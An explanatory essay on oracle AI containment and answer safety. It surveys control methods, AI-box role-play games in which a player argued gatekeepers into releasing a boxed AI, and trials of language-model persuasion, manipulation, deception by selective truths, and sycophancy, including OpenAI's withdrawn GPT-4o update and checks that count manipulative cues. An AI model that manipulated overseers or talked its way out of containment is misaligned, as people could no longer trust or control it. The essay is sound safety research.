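# Is the Answer Safe? Containing an Oracle AI and Checking What It Says

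## What containment covers and what it leaves open

An oracle AI is an AI system that is allowed to affect the world only by answering questions. The proposal comes from research on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person at most intellectual work. It is appealing because a machine with no robotic limbs and no internet connection seems to have few ways of hurting anyone. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

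An oracle AI is dangerous partly because it might get out and partly because of what it tells people. Containment here means the measures that stop an AI from affecting the world except through its answers. Answer content means what an answer says and what happens when people read it and act on it. Good containment does not make that content harmless. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) observe that even an AI behind a perfect barrier affects the world through its answers, since that is what the answers are for.

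Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Katja Grace summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*, compares the oracle with two other kinds of system. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own, possibly in pursuit of very long-range objectives. In a malaria outbreak, an oracle asked for help would print a plan, a genie told to end the outbreak would start spraying, and a sovereign might start spraying without being asked. These differences are less sharp than they look, because each kind could more or less do the work of the others. If a government carries out every plan its oracle prints, the oracle is in effect a genie. The safeguard is the person who decides whether to act on the oracle's answer, and it is only as good as that person's ability to judge the answer.

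### Three groups of control methods

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong's shorter companion to the 2012 paper, sorts the available methods into three groups: limiting what the system can do, shaping its goals, and catching it when it misbehaves.

Armstrong calls the first group capability control. The physical measures include a metal cage that blocks radio signals, a concrete bunker, no moving parts within the system's reach, and perhaps explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. They are deliberately crude, because a clever machine might hack an advanced electronic lock but cannot break down a wall. Other measures in this group limit information. Operators can reset the system after each run, which hinders some long-term plans, or narrow the channel through which it replies. Armstrong expected less from restricting what goes in, because every question reveals something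 and nobody can calculate how much a superintelligence would infer from it.

Motivational control concerns the system's goals. Developers might reward good behaviour during training, write explicit rules, or specify a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. According to Armstrong, rewarding good behaviour is much easier than writing the right utility function, but it is much harder to confirm afterwards what the system has learned. A rule that keeps "the system" inside a box has to define the system to include its hardware, copies of its code, slightly altered copies, and any set of separate programs that together behave as it would.

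The third group, checks and balances, is meant to detect dangerous behaviour early. Operators can leave forbidden resources within reach as bait, though Armstrong thought this nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap. They can put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate, so that a lie goes undetected only if every oracle tells the same one. They can also choose their questions carefully and audit a random sample of the answers.

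In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom note that spatial restrictions, which confine the system's influence to a particular region, do not cover the content of its answers, which needs separate treatment. The same is true of nearly everything in the first group. A concrete wall stops a robot arm but not an answer that people carry out through the door themselves. Armstrong concedes in the companion paper that even a narrow reply channel leaves room for manipulation through what the answers say. The other two groups do address the content of answers, but Armstrong considered checks probably too uncertain to rely on, and motivational control was unfinished and still is.

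### A sealed machine designs a drug

Suppose the containment is perfect. Doctors ask the machine for a drug to treat a certain cancer, and it prints a molecular structure and a recipe. Chemists make the drug and patients take it. Humans carry out every physical step after the printing, but this could still end badly in at least five ways.

The answer may be false or slanted, whether through deceit or an honest mistake. The molecule might not work, or it might work but cause liver damage that the accompanying report leaves out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, used a similar case in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, in which an oracle gives a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people cannot verify that the protein will fold as promised. Software has since made folding easier to check, but showing that a protein folds correctly falls far short of showing that it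 is a safe medicine.

Second, the answer might manipulate the reader, which means persuading them in a way that bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. The report might play on a chemist's grief for a dying relative so that the chemist skips the toxicity tests, and every sentence in it could still be accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke worry mainly about manipulation, and list feigned benevolence, bribery and blackmail among the ways an oracle might talk its controllers into giving it more power.

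Even if the recipe is correct and the report is fair, the chemistry may also show a reader how to make a poison. Bostrom calls this an information hazard, a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. The doctors who asked may be entirely trustworthy, but others who later read the answer could use it to do harm.

Forecasts pose a further difficulty because an answer can bring about what it predicts. Suppose the doctors ask whether the drug will reach the market within five years. If the oracle says no, investors withdraw, the trials stop and the forecast comes true. If it says yes, the money might arrive and make that forecast true instead. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that several forecasts can each be consistent with the effects of publishing them. Accuracy then cannot determine which forecast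 the oracle gives, and whatever does determine it also determines whether the patients get a drug.

The last way is the hardest to detect. If a thousand molecules would cure the cancer equally well, the oracle's choice among them amounts to about ten yes-or-no decisions that the question left open. The molecule it returns may cure the disease but also, for example, leave patients dependent on a dosing schedule that only the oracle can calculate. The drug would still pass a test of whether it cures the cancer. Armstrong's companion paper describes brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills".

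One answer can do several of these things at once, but they are worth separating because a remedy for one often does nothing for the rest. For example, rewarding accuracy addresses the false report but does little about the poison recipe.

### Why "safe" differs from "true"

Only the first of the five harms requires a false answer, and many false answers are harmless, such as the suggestion of a useless molecule that fails its first laboratory test. An answer's safety depends not only on whether it is true, but also on who reads it, what they do next, and which other true answers the oracle could have given.

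Yudkowsky relays a reader's example in which a patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle reports, with very high reliability, that death is unavoidable and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease with no treatment cost. The report scores very well on predictive accuracy.

In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) model an oracle whose advice is public, so both a defender and an attacker can read it. The two play a zero-sum game, in which whatever one gains the other loses. If A is the table of the defender's payoffs, p the probabilities with which the defender picks rows, and q those with which the attacker picks columns, then the defender's expected payoff is pᵀAq. Both players may be unable to work out the best p from scratch, but once it is known, the attacker's best q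 is comparatively easy to find in almost every such game. The attacker keeps the columns that hold the defender to the lowest payoff, then finds the mixture of them that makes every row the defender uses equally good by solving a set of linear equations with exactly one solution.

So if the attacker can solve such equations and compute anything the defender can, public advice that always gives the defender the best strategy always does the same for the attacker. The theorem does not show that the defender loses by asking, because the best p guarantees a certain payoff whatever the attacker does. But the advice removes the chance that the attacker blunders, and anyone who has not read it now faces a better-informed opponent.

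In a second result, Mattsson and colleagues show that an oracle that says nothing false can still change how well a defender does by choosing which truths to publish. Their game has four equally likely states of the world. Knowing the state helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. With no advice, the defender expects a payoff of 1/2. If the oracle always announces the state, the defender still expects 1/2, because the gains and losses cancel. If it announces the state only when that helps the defender, and otherwise sends a message that does not distinguish the other two states, the defender's expected payoff rises to 3/4.

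This weakens one of the better arguments for building oracles. Armstrong reasoned in the companion paper that libertarians and communists would want very different things from an AI that acts in the world, but would agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. That agreement would be very useful if accuracy were enough. But someone has to decide which true answers to withhold, or which of two self-fulfilling forecasts to print, and libertarians and communists would probably disagree about those decisions too.

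### Answers from a system without goals

A natural objection is that all this assumes a scheming machine. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a "tool" AI that would have no goals of its own to scheme for. It would work out which action would best achieve a given aim and show the result to its user, much as a map service shows a route.

Yudkowsky's reply starts with the example of a map service, which uses a shortcut method to find a reasonably good route instead of examining every possible one. The details of the method affect which good route it returns, and far more depends on those details in harder problems. So the fifth kind of harm, a correct answer with a bad side effect, can occur without malice, because the user's question alone doesn't determine which correct answer the system gives.

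Armstrong goes further in *Tools versus agents*, arguing that the ranking itself can favour plans with bad side effects. Suppose the tool ranks plans by how likely they are to succeed once people adopt them. A plan whose harm shows early ranks low, because people would notice and stop, but one whose harm shows late can rank high. Plans that keep people coming back for more advice also do well, because access to a superintelligence makes almost any plan likelier to succeed. Readers of the essay objected that a true tool would report which plans score best without taking into account how its report affects anyone. The disagreement seems to depend on whether the scoring counts the reader's reaction. If it does, the tool behaves much like a manipulator, whether or not it has goals. If it doesn't, Armstrong's argument loses much of its force, though the side effects of the plan itself remain.

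Veedrac makes a related case in a short story, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. A text model with no wants and no memory is asked for a better way to get many paperclips by tomorrow. It replies with a few lines of code that prompt the model for ideas, prompt it again for programs to carry them out, and run those programs. The code is an effective answer, and it becomes an agent once somebody runs it. The story's later steps, in which the programs multiply into a runaway system, are speculation, but the first step is ordinary, since people run code written by language models every day.

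Yoshua Bengio, who leads the best-known current project to build an answerer without goals, also relies on more than the absence of goals. His team argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and means of acting together, so removing the goals removes that danger. But the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues includes a guardrail that can withhold the predictor's answers before they reach the user. Their safety argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people. An honest predictor may well have no reason to deceive the doctors in the drug case, but it could still be wrong about the liver, and its recipe for the poison would still be correct.

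### What present systems can and cannot show

Most chatbots and AI agents in use today are not oracles, because they search the web, run code and operate other software. *SEAM* (2026) found that agents operating computers carried out harmful actions when the only sign of the hazard was on the screen. Stating the hazard in the user's instruction cut the rate to between 1.1% and 22% for general-purpose models, but two specialised computer-use agents still carried out the harmful action in 71.6% and 50.7% of cases.

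Such failures occur because containment failed or was absent. But when someone types a question and reads the reply of a model that uses no tools, the model can affect that person only through its text. An experiment on that exchange therefore tests answer content, whatever else the model could do in other settings. If text from today's models can mislead people or teach them something dangerous, a sealed box around the same models would not have prevented it. Finding that the text is harmless, though, would be only weak evidence about the answers of a much more capable machine.

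## Persuasion by text alone: role-plays and controlled trials

Years before language models could hold a conversation, people tested whether text alone could get an AI out of its box by having a human play the AI. Yudkowsky played the AI in two games over a private chat channel, in March and July 2002. Nathan Russell and then David McFadzean played the gatekeeper, who could release the AI. Yudkowsky had at least two hours to argue for release, and if he failed he owed the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers let the AI out. He later reported playing three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

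After the second game he wrote down the rules. The AI player could not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for the agreed time but could resist in any way, including flat refusal. If the gatekeeper demanded a cancer cure as proof of good faith, the AI player could declare that the cure existed and worked. Only a knowing, voluntary release counted as a win, so a gatekeeper who accepted the blueprint for a dangerous machine had not lost, although with a real oracle this is probably a greater worry than a knowing release.

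Nobody else knows what the players said, because both sides promised to keep it secret. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he thought anyone who read the winning argument would insist that it would never have worked on them. But secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether the argument persuaded the gatekeeper, who might have given in out of boredom or to make the danger look more serious. The players were also few and unusual. Yudkowsky played only against people who favoured boxing an AI and said they could not imagine one talking its way out. They stood to lose only a small payment and some pride.

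Later players have published similar results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one gatekeeper's defeat, and in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win in each role. People who tried and failed had less reason to write about it, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The results support the modest claim that a determined person can sometimes talk another into releasing an imaginary machine when little is at stake. A superintelligence might argue far better than Yudkowsky, and a real gatekeeper would have far more reason to refuse, so the games are weak evidence of how a real contest would go.

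### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Controlled trials provide much better data on a narrower question. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, then rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the difference between the two groups' final ratings measures the effect.

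One of the most persuasive models was a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which moved opinion by almost 12 points. In an earlier comparison, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after the conversation, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Two versions of GPT-4o of roughly equal size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Giving a model personal information about the user added less than half a point, which is surprising given how much concern there is about personally targeted propaganda.

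Hackenburg and colleagues also trained some models to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies, the second model scored them, and the system sent the one with the highest score. For open models, this added 2.3 points to an estimated effect of 7.3 points. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop did as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Choosing each reply by its expected effect on the reader is close to the ranking that Armstrong worried about in *Tools versus agents*.

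The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions. The instruction to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

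But the models' claims were less accurate when the models were most persuasive. An automatic fact-checker, which the researchers compared with professional human checkers, rated 81% of 466,769 claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining every helpful feature would shift opinion by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across the trials.

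False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Perhaps a model that must produce many claims in a short time runs out of good ones.

### Champion debaters and a slower machine

A shift of 10 points is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled human could do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders had incentives to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. One group was 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international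 competition. They chose the issues themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them.

The AI outperformed every group. The figures below, from Hackenburg and colleagues, are points on the same 0 to 100 scale, measured against a neutral, non-political conversation.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
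| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment. Measured the same way, the debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching. No individual human did better than the AI's average. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

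Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness improved by 1.0 point, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

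The researchers then restricted the AI to about human speed and length. Without the restriction, it answered in under a second and wrote 294 words per reply, whereas the debaters had taken about 95 seconds and averaged 54 words. Under the restriction, it took 92 seconds on average and wrote about 55 words, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Experts could therefore match the AI only when they had coaching and the AI was held to human speed and length.

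The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims in each conversation, down from 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by only about half as much. The conversations contained almost as many exchanges as before, so participants were still engaged. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims strongly predicted how much opinions moved. These results suggest that the AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of material it could produce, rather than from a psychological technique unknown to humans.

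The result suggests that making an oracle answer slowly and briefly is a simple but limited precaution. The restricted AI still shifted opinion by nearly 10 points, compared with nearly 14 for the unrestricted one, so the restriction removed only about 30% of the effect. The researchers changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more. They also kept the same fact-heavy strategy in both conditions, and an AI limited to 55 words at a time might be more persuasive with a different one. The limit also rules out some useful answers, such as a recipe for a new drug, which will not fit into 55 words. The proposal to limit an answer to a few bits is much more restrictive and relies on a different argument.

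In the last experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of either kind of conversation on donations.

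The changes in opinion also faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This would reassure an operator less than a voter, because an operator can release a machine or approve its plan soon after hearing its argument.

### Right and wrong answers on a quiz

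Political opinions cannot be scored as right or wrong, so these trials cannot show whether people ended up closer to the truth. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz instead. The 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while the others chatted about each question with a partner, either a person paid for successful persuasion or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

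| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Worked alone | 70.2% |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude's persuasiveness raised people's scores when Claude argued for the right answer and lowered them when it argued for a wrong one. The drop was slightly larger than the gain, although that may be because a score of 70% has more room to fall than to rise. Even when Claude tried to mislead them, people got more than half of the questions right.

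The researchers repeated the exercise with DeepSeek v3. It lowered accuracy by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 8.3 when it argued for right ones. It was more persuasive than the humans only when deceiving people. This comparison is weaker evidence because it reused the humans from the first experiment. Both models are also well behind those in use today.

People became more wary as the quiz went on. At the start, they followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed the human persuaders. That lead shrank by about one point with each further question, almost entirely on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments followed Claude less often afterwards (60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%), but resisting a human persuader in the same way had no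 such effect.

This is encouraging for oracles whose answers people can check, because people would stop trusting such a machine after catching it in a few lies. But people caught Claude on questions where they already had a good idea of the answer. A superintelligent oracle would mostly answer questions that nobody else could, so its readers would have fewer chances to catch it.

### From a changed opinion to a breach of duty

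None of these people broke a rule. Coming to favour a policy differs from unlocking a machine against orders or approving a design without the required tests. Even a voter's change of mind may not lead to action. The Vanguard report *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments before elections in Canada and Poland in which about one respondent in ten changed their stated voting intention after talking to a chatbot, though David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out that intentions are not the same as votes.

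Some trials do measure actions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose a book to receive. Persuasion by a language model nearly tripled the rate at which they chose sponsored titles. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered participants two virtual index funds, one plainly worse than the other. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of participants who chose the better one fell by almost 30 percentage points, and telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome did not protect them. So people will sometimes follow an AI against their own interest, even when they have reason to be suspicious. However, the participants in these trials had no instructions to refuse, no colleagues watching and no disaster to fear.

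Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

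Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the large effects seen in the laboratory occur in the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology.

An oracle's operator resembles the people who had the open conversation, because reading the answers is the operator's job. But a machine that openly pleaded for release would alarm any trained operator, so it would probably have to include its case in answers about other things. The covert chatbot did this and had little effect, which may be partly because few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. An operator who consults an oracle about the same project every day would give it many more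 chances to persuade.

Average effects can also hide the risk that matters here, because a campaign has to move thousands of people but a boxed machine might need to persuade only one. Suppose, for illustration, that each conversation has an independent 1% chance of ending in a serious breach. Over 100 conversations, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the machine has to persuade two people separately, the chance falls to 0.01% per attempt and about 1% over 100 attempts. Yudkowsky suggested testing a committee of gatekeepers in this way. Two people who read the same answer may well fall for the same argument, so the real benefit would be smaller. No trial has measured the actual chance of a breach per conversation.

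However, an AI may not need anyone to break a rule in order to influence decisions. In an Anthropic experiment described in Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, 50 professional analysts used AI agents to help evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farm cooperative. They made four choices of method, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent had instructions to argue for it convincingly without distorting the data. Analysts who had already formed a view switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. Most of them reused its arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% acknowledged doing so.

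Anthropic's researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, so everyday influence may be weaker. They also gave the analysts no wrong option to choose, but much expert work is like that, including the choice between a thousand molecules that would all treat the same cancer. In such work, an operator can follow every rule and still be steered to the option the AI prefers.

### When the facts do the persuading

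Much of this persuasion looks like ordinary teaching. People who argued with Claude about the right answer to a quiz question left knowing more than people who worked alone. *New Atlas' Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports on a chatbot that countered false beliefs about two recent attacks on American political figures, using evidence suited to each person's reasons for holding them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving reasons that the listener can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something else. A separate Google DeepMind trial tried to measure this distinction. An oracle has to change minds to be useful, for example by giving doctors accurate evidence that convinces them to test a good drug.

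This is a good reply as long as the facts are true and fairly chosen. The 2026 experiments give little reason to think listeners can tell when claims are false. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Wrong claims also left people feeling just as well informed as correct ones.

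In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models raised belief about as effectively as they lowered it. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories, and later corrections undid the effect on people who had already heard the false case. These remedies are useful when a person misuses an obedient model, but they offer less protection against an oracle that deceives of its own accord, since it might ignore the instruction.

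Accurate claims can also be a biased selection, and AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) notes that arguments made from them can "still mislead by omission". Suppose doctors think a new drug is as likely to be safe as not, and an oracle picks 37 true and independent findings to show them. The unrestricted AI made that many claims in a typical conversation. Each finding is 10% more likely if the drug is safe than if it isn't. If the doctors take the findings as a fair sample, they should multiply their odds by 1.1 for each one. Since 1.1³⁷ is about 34, they end up roughly 97% confident that the drug is safe.

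If the oracle left out 37 equally strong findings on the other side, the full record would leave the odds where they started. Every claim in the answer would still pass a fact-check, and the readers would have reasoned correctly from what they saw. Readers who knew the answer was one-sided could discount it, but they would need some idea of what was left out to know by how much.

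## Testing answers for manipulation: a withdrawn update and a trial with 10,101 people

A fact-check will pass an answer made of true but selectively chosen facts, so a developer might also read answers for signs of manipulation, such as flattery, threats or pressure. This can work only if an answer's wording shows roughly how it will affect the reader. A faulty update to ChatGPT and a large trial by Google DeepMind both suggest that the wording often doesn't show this.

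### The update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then talked to, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers use "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with users or praise them more than they deserve. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

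The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful on their own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

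The update then went through the usual review. It generally did well on automated tests of maths, coding, chat quality and personality. The safety tests mostly covered malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had tests for deception and false claims, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version.

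The expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, came closest to finding the problem. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about a change in tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch review had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to its good numbers than to the testers' impressions and launched the update.

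The user trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same measure as the training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on thumbs-up ratings makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores better in a trial that counts those ratings. The trial involved real people, but it measured whether they liked the answers rather than how the answers affected them.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch review and block launches over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. These are sensible changes for a consumer product, where the company found the fault after watching real use for two days and could restore the old version. But an oracle's operators might already have acted on an answer before anyone found the fault.

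### What agreement does to people

Later experiments show that flattery can change how people judge their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also took the writer's side 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

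In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The experiment had no neutral model, so part of the gap may come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves.

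A checker that looked for gushing language would probably have missed much of this. Cheng and colleagues rewrote replies to be either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and the change of tone had no detectable effect on readers' judgements of who was right. Readers often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so asking them would not have helped much either.

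Agreement can mislead even someone who reasons correctly, much as one-sided findings misled the doctors in the drug example. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models an AI that picks examples to fit the user's theory instead of sampling them from the world. For illustration, suppose a hidden process produces whole numbers from 1 to 100, and a user thinks it equally likely that the process produces all of them or only the even ones. The AI shows the user five even numbers. Each is twice as likely if the process produces only even numbers, so a user who takes the five for a fair sample ends up 97% sure of something false. If the numbers had been drawn at random, there would have been a 97% chance of at least one odd number, which would have refuted the theory.

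All five examples are genuine, and a checker would find no flattering sentence. In a similar task in the paper's experiment, people tried to work out a rule behind number sequences. The 105 participants who used an unmodified GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared test scores with effects on people. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini under four sets of instructions and measured how often it still gave the right answer after repeated pushback. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions.

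| Instructions to the model | Right answers under pressure | Discussions after which the person's opinion had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | 36.1% |
| None | 59.6% | 37.7% |
| Be mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% |
| Be strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% |

The versions scored very differently on the test, but how often people changed their opinions did not detectably differ. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. People did lose confidence in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version, compared with 3.6% for the version without instructions. They also rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, which is the same preference that misled OpenAI. Naveed and Fain also cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic political conversations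 made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. So sycophancy does affect people, but a model's score on a sycophancy test may be a poor predictor of how often it will change their minds.

### Counting manipulative cues

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both the wording of a model's answers and their effect on people. They ran nine studies at Google DeepMind, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 people in total. The model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

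Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the study, they said how much they supported a policy, how they would split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions.

The control group read information cards that favoured one option. Everyone else talked with the AI for at least five exchanges, while it pursued a hidden goal of winning them over to one option. Under "explicit steering", the researchers also instructed the AI to use particular manipulative techniques. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it no such instructions and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Because the cards were also one-sided, the comparison measures what the AI added to the effect of reading one-sided information.

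Participants then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. They could, for example, sign a petition, donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, invest it in their chosen funds, or give up some of it for a trial of the supplement.

To measure wording, Akbulut and colleagues chose eight manipulative cues with the help of outside academics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning an out-group
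- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- making people doubt their own perception
- making people doubt the people and institutions around them

A second language model checked every response from the policy studies for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

The table gives percentages calculated from the participant counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially opposed the option that the cards or the AI favoured.

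| | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Both versions of the AI clearly beat the cards at changing people's minds about policy and finance, and at getting them to invest. The differences in donations and in supplement trials were too small to distinguish from chance.

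In the policy studies, the AI told to manipulate used the cues more than three times as often as the AI with only a hidden goal, but did not do detectably better on any of the four outcomes measured. Across all three subjects, only three of the twelve comparisons between the two versions showed a difference. All three favoured the AI told to manipulate, and two were in health, where people found the AI with only a hidden goal repetitive and not very knowledgeable. So instructions to manipulate can help, but nobody counted cues in the health studies, and it is unclear whether the cues made the difference.

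Some cues may even backfire. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded in those where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on institutions. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. The AI may also have appealed to fear with people who were already resisting.

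### What the wording leaves out

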